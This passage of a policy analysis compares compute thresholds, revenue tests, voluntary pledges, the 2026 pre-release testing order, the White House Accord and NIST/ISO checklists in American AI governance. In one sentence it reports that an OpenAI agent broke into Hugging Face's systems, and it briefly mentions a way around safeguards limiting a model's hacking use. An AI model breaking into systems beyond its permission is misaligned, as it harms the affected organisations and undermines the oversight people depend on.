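Models above the lower threshold, 10^25, have so far come out a little more slowly than Kumar and Manning forecast. The first, OpenAI's GPT-4, came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI had listed 33 by the middle of 2025, or about 15 a year. At that pace, the total would be about 84 by the end of 2028, below their range of 103 to 306. From mid-2025, developers would need to release an average of 20 a year to reach the low end and 78 to reach the high end. Kumar and Manning expected the yearly number to rise, and a modest rise would be enough for the low end. Epoch AI's list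 is too old to show whether the number has risen.

Better training methods let a small firm build a given product with fewer operations and stay under the threshold for longer. But a startup competes with what its rivals offer this year, so it is likely to use some of the saved compute for a larger training run.

### Money tests and movable thresholds

A money test prevents most of this drift, because cheaper chips don't raise a company's revenue to $500 million. Developer C could train with 10^26 operations in 2036, for perhaps $10 million, and still have no obligations under Anthropic's framework. Inflation does erode money tests, because at 3% a year a $1 billion threshold would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. The framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation, and under FRONTIER the regulator must consider inflation when reviewing the bill's figures.

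But as compute gets cheaper, the law will in practice regulate firms by their size, even though it still mentions compute. The threshold of 10^25 operations now excludes many wealthy software companies that have never trained a large model. Once a training run of that size costs about $1 million, the threshold will exclude hardly any company with a serious AI business, and revenue or research spending will decide who has duties. Sacks's prediction about "most of Silicon Valley" is then more plausible than his complaint about startups, since many established software firms may by that time earn $500 million a year from products with AI in them.

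Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept that outcome, since in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) they want the law to target large companies from the start. They also doubt that a regulator could easily keep a compute threshold up to date.

The lowest tier of FRONTIER has no revenue or spending test, so the drift affects it, as it does the lower tier in the three states. A startup that could afford a run of 10^26 operations in the mid-2030s would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. These duties are light, but the startup would also be subject to the emergency powers and daily fines. To address this, the bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official must review them at least every two years, publish the reasoning, and give 180 days' notice of any change.

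An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The European Commission has the widest discretion, because it can raise or lower its threshold.

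Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covered every model within a factor of ten of the record, and their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest runs are now around 10^27, as Sacks's figure implies, this rule would set the threshold at about 10^26, the same as FRONTIER's. The threshold would then rise automatically with the record, but developers would lose certainty, as they would under Hooker's percentile.

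FRONTIER lets the Under Secretary raise its compute thresholds but not lower them, which protects small developers well but is weaker against dangerous models that need little compute. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers who present catastrophic risk and leaves out those who don't, taking into account improvements in both algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 in 2029, and a new method later made models dangerous at 10^26, only Congress could lower it again.

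## Company pledges and voluntary testing before release

While legislators argued over thresholds, the Biden and Trump administrations both persuaded AI companies to promise precautions that no law required. None of these agreements sets a compute threshold. If they still cover the same firms as the laws do, compute may matter even without a threshold. By 2026 it had become doubtful how voluntary the promises were, because the government had shown that it could take a company's best model off the market.

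### The 2023 White House pledges

The Biden White House collected pledges from AI companies in three rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen made the same eight commitments. They promised to let testers attack their models, share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, study social harms, and support work on problems such as climate change.

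The pledges covered only certain models, and the definition changed between rounds. In July they covered models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Only a developer at the frontier could build such a model, so this wording worked much like a compute threshold that rises as the leading models improve. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Cohere's next model would then count even if it was well behind GPT-4. The new wording suited companies of any size, but the eight commitments stayed the same, and some made little sense for the companies that joined in September. Several of these companies, for example, hardly developed models and had few weights to guard.

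Signing the pledges put little burden on companies, which probably explains why so many signed. The White House created no system for monitoring the pledges and no penalty for breaking them, and the companies promised to keep them only until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises by turning the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an insider-threat programme. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, outscored all ten non-members.

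The pledges seem to have had real force only for the firms with the most compute, but the scores are weak evidence for that. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on weight security. Large developers also employ more people to write the public documents on which the scores were based. Wang and colleagues suspect, too, that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges would mostly have described what those firms were already doing.

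The individual scores don't closely follow compute or money either. Inflection signed in July and is on Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 operations, yet it scored 37%, the same as Palantir and Stability AI. Apple could have outspent almost every other company, although it had only five months between signing and the cut-off. The high scorers are all members of the Forum, which publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments.

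Voluntary reporting schemes can leave outsiders less well informed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers report incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to the government and to each other. Only developers that contributed would see what others had reported. This rule discourages free-riding and gives every frontier developer a good reason to join. But a startup that adapts other companies' models might have nothing to contribute, and it would then miss warnings about those models.

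### From the Seoul commitments to California law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Half came from developers on Epoch AI's list: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, the Emirati company G42, the Korean internet company Naver and Magic, an American startup that makes coding models. Evidently, some developers wrote frameworks without being known for a frontier-scale training run.

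METR compared the twelve documents on nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Adding up its entries by company gives this result:

| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |

The count shows only whether an element is present, so a vague promise counts the same as a precise one. Still, Magic included more elements than xAI or Nvidia, which have far more money. Cohere's document has the fewest, partly because it deals with different risks, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. That seems a reasonable choice for a company that sells models to businesses, and Cohere was free to make it because the framework is voluntary.

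California's SB 53 then made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. Anthropic, which had published its own policy in 2023 and endorsed the law, described it as "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". METR's comparison supports this, since nine of the twelve companies already had thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, which SB 53 requires large developers to describe. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased.

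A law modelled on what leading companies already do costs those companies the least to follow, which raises a standard worry about regulatory capture. Under SB 53, the firms at a disadvantage would be other very large companies that had done less, such as xAI. The law requires Magic or Cohere to have a framework only if they pass both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It therefore imposes a stronger duty than the pledges did, but on fewer companies. A dozen firms had published frameworks voluntarily, and the law compels perhaps five to eight of them.

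Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go further. Separating the two is sensible legal practice, but it also means the company can make the voluntary policy less ambitious without changing what it has promised in the compliance framework.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

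Some developers were already letting the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute by the end of 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to similar testing by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

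On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that turned these separate arrangements into a programme. Officials had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws in widely used software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made testing mandatory. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that a later draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, companies asked for 14, and the final order set the limit at 30. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the order.

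The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies;
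- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose with the government which trusted partners get early access.

This is close to what critics of compute thresholds wanted, because whether a model qualifies depends on how good it is at hacking, not on its size. The disadvantage is that a developer can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies. Operations can be counted before a training run, but the benchmark and the threshold here are both secret, and officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company that already talks to the agency every week can ask, but a laboratory with a dozen staff may not know whom to ask, or that it should.

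The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create compulsory licensing. Ropes & Gray's client alert, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nonetheless describes the arrangement as voluntary "in form". Events the next month partly supported that caution.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the restriction took effect immediately and the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

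Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's directive to Anthropic the first known American use of export controls of this kind on an AI model. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government had not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June order's promise about licensing did not protect Anthropic, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and export controls rest on other laws.

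Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick's letter noted the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for testing models' security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited for the time being to some American organisations, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026).

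OpenAI avoided a ban by accepting a slower release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company showed officials its plans and, at their request, began with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and a wider release followed in July. Quartz (2026) notes that a government-curated list of users went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. OpenAI took part but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

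In both cases, officials acted because of what the models could do, especially in cybersecurity, and did not cite compute as a reason. But only developers with very large training budgets were building models with capabilities that worried them.

Neither company was small, and Anthropic could absorb the loss. Its revenue that month was running at $47 billion a year, according to Cravath, and it could still sell its other models. A startup with a single model would have had nothing to sell for 19 days. Small firms were also among the customers who lost Fable 5 overnight, though few could have come to depend on it because it had been on sale only for days. During the GPT-5.6 preview, startups that were not on the approved list had to wait while others used the better model. These firms had no duties under the order, but it still limited which models they could use.

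### The framework that the White House did not publish

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process, and officials presented it to a group of companies on 4 August. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Industry had already commented on a draft, but at the meeting the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the final document, and it did not plan to publish it. Companies have since relied largely on memory, and outsiders have relied largely on what attendees told reporters.

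According to those accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. In September, one person familiar with the framework told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 2026).

For the review, developers submit a model as close to finished as possible, and officials from several agencies examine it for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. The limit on employee access could matter a great deal. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that earlier proposals often overlooked companies' use of their own unreleased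 models. However, the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents, even though an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible framework at a conference that week, arguing that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. That phrase is too strong for the framework alone, since companies can decline to take part. It fits better in light of the Fable 5 episode, because companies that decline know what Commerce can do instead.

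### The White House Accord

Trump and company leaders signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers the companies' own controls but not government testing. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The six signatories include SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, so it was at least possible to refuse.

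The Accord originally had no deadlines. The administration met the six companies on 3 December and announced some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

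These dates come sooner than the legal deadlines, since Illinois does not require audits until 2028. But the Accord carries no penalty, and the public would learn about a missed deadline only if a company or the White House disclosed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the firms are partly promising what they already do.

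The six companies also promise in the Accord to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could affect smaller firms. The text refers to firms "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy models than train them. A hospital software company could therefore be judged by standards that six of its possible suppliers wrote. The lawyers also warn that competitors who agree on standards may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

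### Whether the same firms were bound

The table compares each voluntary step with Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 operations, which may by now be missing Amazon and Microsoft.

| Voluntary step | Firms known to have taken part | Of these, on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | 7 | 5 |
| White House pledges, September 2023 and July 2024 | 9 | 1 |
| Published safety frameworks, by December 2025 | 12 | 6 |
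| White House briefing on testing, August 2026 | at least 6 | 5 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | 6 |

When the White House invited only a handful of companies, it got nearly the same firms that a compute threshold would have selected. The Accord's six companies are Nvidia and the five that very probably count as large developers under California's law. When organisers invited more widely, as in September 2023 and at Seoul, about half or more of the participants had no publicly known model above the threshold. So whether a checklist without a compute number became a rule for the richest developers depended mostly on whom the organisers invited.

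Compute may only partly explain which firms officials invited in 2026, because those firms also had the most users, the most revenue and the models that had caused the year's security incidents.

The White House steps also did not cover any of the Chinese, French or Saudi developers on the list. A pledge binds only the companies that agree to it, while a law like the EU's can bind any company that sells in its territory. Whether a regime has a compute threshold therefore makes a large difference for foreign developers.

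### Small laboratories and open weights

The American voluntary regime does not cover a small laboratory with a modest closed model, so the laboratory avoids a wait of up to 30 days before each release. For a startup that spends $3 million a month, a month's delay would cost about $3 million.

An uninvited company may also lose customers. According to Nolan, small and open-source laboratories worry that the framework will favour closed-source models that are "government-approved". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, made a similar argument in a letter to Trump on 9 September with 27 other organisations, including Public Citizen and the R Street Institute. They wrote that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Neither Nolan nor the letter gives an example of a buyer who rejected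 a small laboratory's model for this reason, so the harm is plausible but unproven. Publishing the framework would remove much of the problem at almost no cost, since an uninvited company could then at least decide whether to volunteer.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The exemption applies to a two-person project and to Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 rivals the best American models. Nolan reports that some observers expect it to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer regulatory obstacles. Under the EU and state laws, by contrast, a developer above the compute threshold has safety duties even if it publishes the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Companies that work with open weights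 are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to, according to Nolan, so they may be unable to earn the approval that their customers might start to expect.

The exemption probably helps American developers compete with Chinese ones, and the administration could hardly have made Moonshot join a voluntary programme. But the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Commerce could restrict Fable 5 after its release because Anthropic ran the model on systems it controlled. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can keep a copy, so only testing before release could prevent misuse.

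## General-purpose checklists: the NIST framework and ISO 42001

The US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Both are voluntary and, unlike the White House pledges, open to any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI. Neither has a compute threshold. No general law requires a software firm with five staff to adopt either, but its customers might require it to.

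### What the NIST framework contains

NIST released the framework in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out its 72 items under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, staff training and the organisation's attitude to risk.
- Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what its errors could cost.
- Measure covers testing for reliability, safety, security, privacy and bias, both before release and during use.
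- Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found, including how much money and staff time each one gets.

The first item under Govern reads, in full: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." NIST's companion guide, the *AI RMF Playbook*, suggests that an organisation keep track of the laws that apply to its industry, align its risk management with them and train its staff on them. A bank might give this work to a compliance department, while a startup might spend an afternoon with a lawyer and write a two-page memo. Both could fairly claim to have followed the item, because NIST doesn't specify how much documentation is enough.

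NIST says its framework is not a checklist, and users can follow as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST doesn't certify or inspect anyone, so it doesn't respond when a firm skips a suggestion.

Only one item, Measure 2.12, comes close to addressing training compute. It concerns the environmental impact of training and managing models, which depends partly on how much electricity the chips use, but it gives no figure. The item may also change. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in its 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is still working on the revision.

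### Certification to ISO 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers much of the same ground as the NIST framework, but a firm can earn a certificate for following it. Auditors examine how the firm runs its AI work and do not grade its models. Schiff (2026) classifies both documents as process standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*. Schiff argues that auditors can check procedures fairly easily, but that a badly designed process standard encourages firms to tick boxes.

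Private certification firms, not ISO, issue ISO 42001 certificates, and national accreditation bodies check those firms. A company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then assesses its risks and lists which of the standard's controls it applies, with a reason for each one it leaves out. Auditors review the documents, then return to see whether staff follow them. An unexplained omission can delay the certificate until the company fixes it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year and a full one at the end.

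Certifiers quote a price for each client. Larger companies pay more, but usually not in proportion to their size. Suppose a vendor with 15 staff and $3 million in revenue spends $60,000 a year, or 2% of its revenue, on auditors, consultants and its own staff's time. If a vendor with $3 billion in revenue spends ten times as much, it pays 0.02%. These sums are invented, but they show how Sacks's point about fixed costs applies to audits. The audit would cost the small vendor about the same whether its model took 10^22 or 10^24 operations to train.

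### Checklists in research

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, requires authors to include a completed checklist with each paper they submit. One question is whether the paper gives enough information about the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment, such as the type of chip and the running time. The guidelines also tell authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, such as in failed runs. This resembles the whole-project count that Casper and colleagues want regulators to adopt.

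An author can answer "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification, and neither answer is normally a reason for rejection. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist before review. It therefore collects roughly the information that compute laws depend on, but reporting a large amount of compute creates no further duty. The question is the same for a student who used one chip overnight and a company that used 10,000 chips for a month.

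Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019, are looser still. They are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A developer that leaves a section blank usually risks only the disapproval of users who wanted the information. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to disclose some of the same information.

### State laws that refer to the checklists

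Some state legislatures have required firms to follow a recognised framework, and others have offered legal protection to those that do. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares the approaches of five states. Colorado has since abandoned its version, so the table shows the position as of early December 2026.

| Law | How it uses the frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Required organisations using AI for important decisions to run a risk programme aligned with NIST, ISO 42001 or a similar framework; also offered a defence to firms that followed one | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
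| Colorado SB 26-189 | No defence for following a framework | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027; a court order holds back enforcement for a period |
| Texas HB 149 | Protects some firms that find their own violations while following a framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Montana SB 212 | Requires a risk policy that considers NIST, ISO or a similar framework where AI controls critical infrastructure | In the state code since 2025 |
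| California SB 53 | Requires large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate recognised standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires large frontier developers to publish how they handle such standards | Main duties begin in January 2027 |

Colorado's repealed "safe harbour" defence required more than following a framework. According to the terms reproduced by IRMI, a publisher of reference material on risk and insurance, a firm had to discover and cure the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise comply with the named frameworks. Schellman (2025), a certification company, presented ISO 42001 and the NIST framework as help with that law. Because of the repeal, anyone who paid for a certificate only to earn the defence has lost the legal benefit.

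According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), the replacement law also dropped the exemption for small businesses. Small firms still benefit somewhat, because the law requires notices and explanations to consumers instead of annual impact assessments. Lawyers still recommend the frameworks. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises firms to keep any programme they built, and Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects businesses to use such frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Law firms sell this kind of advice, but the paperwork would probably help a firm accused of discrimination.

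The Texas protection is narrower than Fryc's summary, which describes it as a defence for firms that comply with the NIST framework. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a firm escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways. Feedback from others, testing, and following state agency guidelines do not require any framework. An internal review, the fourth way, counts only if the firm substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

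Every firm in Texas also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation left unfixed and up to $200,000 for an incurable one. A small firm that already tests its product and reads its complaints would gain little from the framework under this law, and it would make no sense for it to spend $60,000 a year on an ISO certificate to avoid a $12,000 penalty.

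Other bills would have gone further. Fryc, writing before Colorado's repeal, listed a Washington bill that presumed firms compliant if they followed NIST or ISO 42001, much as European law does for firms that follow its harmonised standards. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would have protected firms against product liability suits. Developers would have had to test and audit their systems and file a data sheet with the attorney general, while organisations that used the systems would have needed only a risk management framework. A startup that trained its own model would therefore have had more to do than a much larger company that bought one.

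### Courts, customers and insurers

A voluntary standard can matter in court even without an AI statute. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides what a reasonable firm would have done, and American courts often accept industry standards as evidence of this. Fryc concludes that the NIST and ISO frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements", but that is probably premature. The decisions cited on the weight of standards involve a school district, a cruise line, car makers and a tyre company. In three of them, following industry standards did not protect a manufacturer, for example because it knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

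Government contracts are a more reliable route. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors must already implement an older NIST catalogue of security controls, although NIST's publications are generally voluntary for private companies. NIST has now drafted security recommendations for AI data centres. If agencies wrote these into contracts, the recommendations would cover the data centres where developers train large models, which is closer to compute governance than anything in the AI framework. But they would still be security rules and would not limit how much compute a customer could use.

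Private customers can pass requirements on in the same way. The NIST framework includes an item on risks from third parties. For generative AI, the agency's supplement, as copied on myctrl.tools, lists risk assessments of suppliers and contract clauses that let a customer evaluate a supplier's AI. A hospital that adopts the framework will have reason to send its software vendors a questionnaire, and a vendor that leaves an answer blank may lose the contract even though it has broken no law.

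An insurer has a similar reason to ask, because the risk of covering a firm with no record of testing is harder to price. It might charge that firm more, or exclude harm caused by AI from the policy. For a small vendor whose customers insist on insurance, these terms could matter more than any of the state laws.

### Who writes the standards

NIST's staff wrote its framework, using public comments and workshops. ISO 42001 came from a joint committee on AI in which national standards bodies vote. The experts they send are mostly volunteers, whose employers pay for their time. Startups can take part in both processes, but a firm with a dozen staff can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings.

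Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, accept that this is a problem. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists and can respond to every proposal. A large firm might also steer a standard towards requirements that raise its smaller rivals' costs. The usual definition of consensus offers limited protection. If civil society groups or startups made up 15% of a committee and most of them objected, the other members could still declare consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants and supporting those who cannot afford to attend.

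They still prefer private standards to regulation, arguing that large companies also dominate lobbying and public consultations. They add that industry experts understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards more quickly. As an example of regulation going out of date, they cite DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly matched leading Western models with much less compute. Commentators concluded that R1 would have made the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 obsolete within months.

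The argument that voluntary standards can be written quickly is weaker than it looks. NIST published its framework two months after ChatGPT appeared and took another 18 months to add the supplement on generative AI. NIST is a public agency, so this doesn't refute the case for private bodies, but Mueller and Yoo admit that procedures meant to keep those bodies legitimate also slow them down. Speed also has risks. Mueller and Yoo describe how governments in the 1980s backed an elaborate set of internet standards designed in advance, which lost to simpler ones that engineers had already tested.

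Perault wrote *AI Model Facts* for Andreessen Horowitz, the investor that favours revenue thresholds. Perault argues that disclosure mandates suit large companies better than small ones, because checking every statement is expensive when mistakes are penalised. Perault would require only a short fact sheet, with items such as the model's release date, supported languages and benchmark scores, and would leave everything else voluntary.

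The same argument applies to voluntary standards once customers insist on them, though Perault gives no figures for what startups pay. Perault would exempt startups that fine-tune someone else's model, because they can't know how the original developer trained it. But a hospital may ask them about that training in a questionnaire, and they can't lobby a legislature to remove the question. Schiff, who analysed more than 500 AI standards, suggests choosing a framework that fits an organisation's capacity. That would help a small vendor only if its customers accepted the lighter framework.

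### Whether compute decides who is bound

Compute plays almost no part in this route. A state government or hospital chooses its requirements based on what it is buying and what could go wrong. A vendor that fine-tuned an open model for $14,000 may have to answer the same questions as OpenAI. The complaint about burden is therefore more plausible here than for the compute thresholds, although it depends on how many customers impose such requirements. The complaint about reach is weaker, since a small model used for medical decisions can face scrutiny even if its training compute never comes near a threshold of 10^26 operations.

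California and New York are exceptions, because their requirements to report on standards apply only above thresholds for compute and revenue. Montana, by contrast, put its clause on NIST and ISO into the Right to Compute Act, which makes it harder for the state to restrict compute. According to the Montana Legislature, government restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources that infringe property rights or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". The same act requires an electricity company that lets AI run its grid to consider the checklists.

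## Diversity requirements and firm size

The AI laws are too new for researchers to know how developers behave on either side of a threshold. Workplace diversity rules are the closest parallel that researchers have tested. They also include size thresholds, compulsory reports and voluntary checklists, and some date from the 1960s. Economists have compared employers just above a threshold with similar ones just below it, and have followed companies that changed their legal form while a quota was coming into force.

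### American workforce reports

Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees have had to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. For federal contractors, the threshold is 50 employees. Companies report how many men and women, and how many workers of each race and ethnicity, they employ in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

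The form sets no diversity target, so a company whose managers are all white men meets its reporting duty by disclosing that. Biden's 2023 order on AI was similar in that developers had to report alarming test results but could continue training.

The EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose abolishing the form and sent a final rule to the White House for review on 9 November, according to *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) by the law firm Duane Morris. The duty to file remains in law until the rule takes effect, but the commission opened no filing window in 2026, and its approval to collect the data expired on 30 November. The commission estimates that the reports cost about 110,000 filers $273 million a year, or roughly $2,500 each. Many employers will still have to report because California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own requirements.

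### What former contractors kept doing

Federal contractors had heavier duties until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Johnson's 1965 Executive Order 11246. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) describes two tiers. Basic duties began at 25 employees and $10,000 in contracts. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 also had to write an affirmative action plan for each workplace. The plan compared the firm's share of minorities and women in each type of job with their share among qualified local people, and set goals and dates for closing any gap. A firm with fewer than 50 employees did not have to write a plan, however large its contracts. California's safety framework requirement similarly exempts an AI developer with no revenue, however large its model.

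Enforcement was light. In 2004 officials reviewed about 1% of the covered workplaces. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from contracting, although more than 500,000 had held contracts since 1972. About half of the 43 had refused to write a plan or hand over personnel data.

Miller used differences in when companies win and lose contracts. The main sample has 36,030 workplaces that won a first contract and later lost their last one, and Miller compared them with workplaces that never had one. Before the first contract, the black share of employees followed the same path in both groups. In the five years after it, the share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points at the contractors, from about 13.5%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the contracts ended. The average workplace in the sample had 170 employees, so each rise amounts to a little over one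 person.

Miller argues that the plans pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and contacts with schools. An employer that has already paid for these has little reason to stop using them. Former contractors that later won another contract showed no more persistence than those that did not, which suggests that the hope of another contract doesn't explain the persistence. Miller could not rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their minds about black workers after hiring more of them.

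This is encouraging for temporary rules, but only those that make a firm build something. The 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months and required only reports, so it probably had little lasting effect. The European requirement to evaluate models could have more, since a developer has to hire people who know how to do it.

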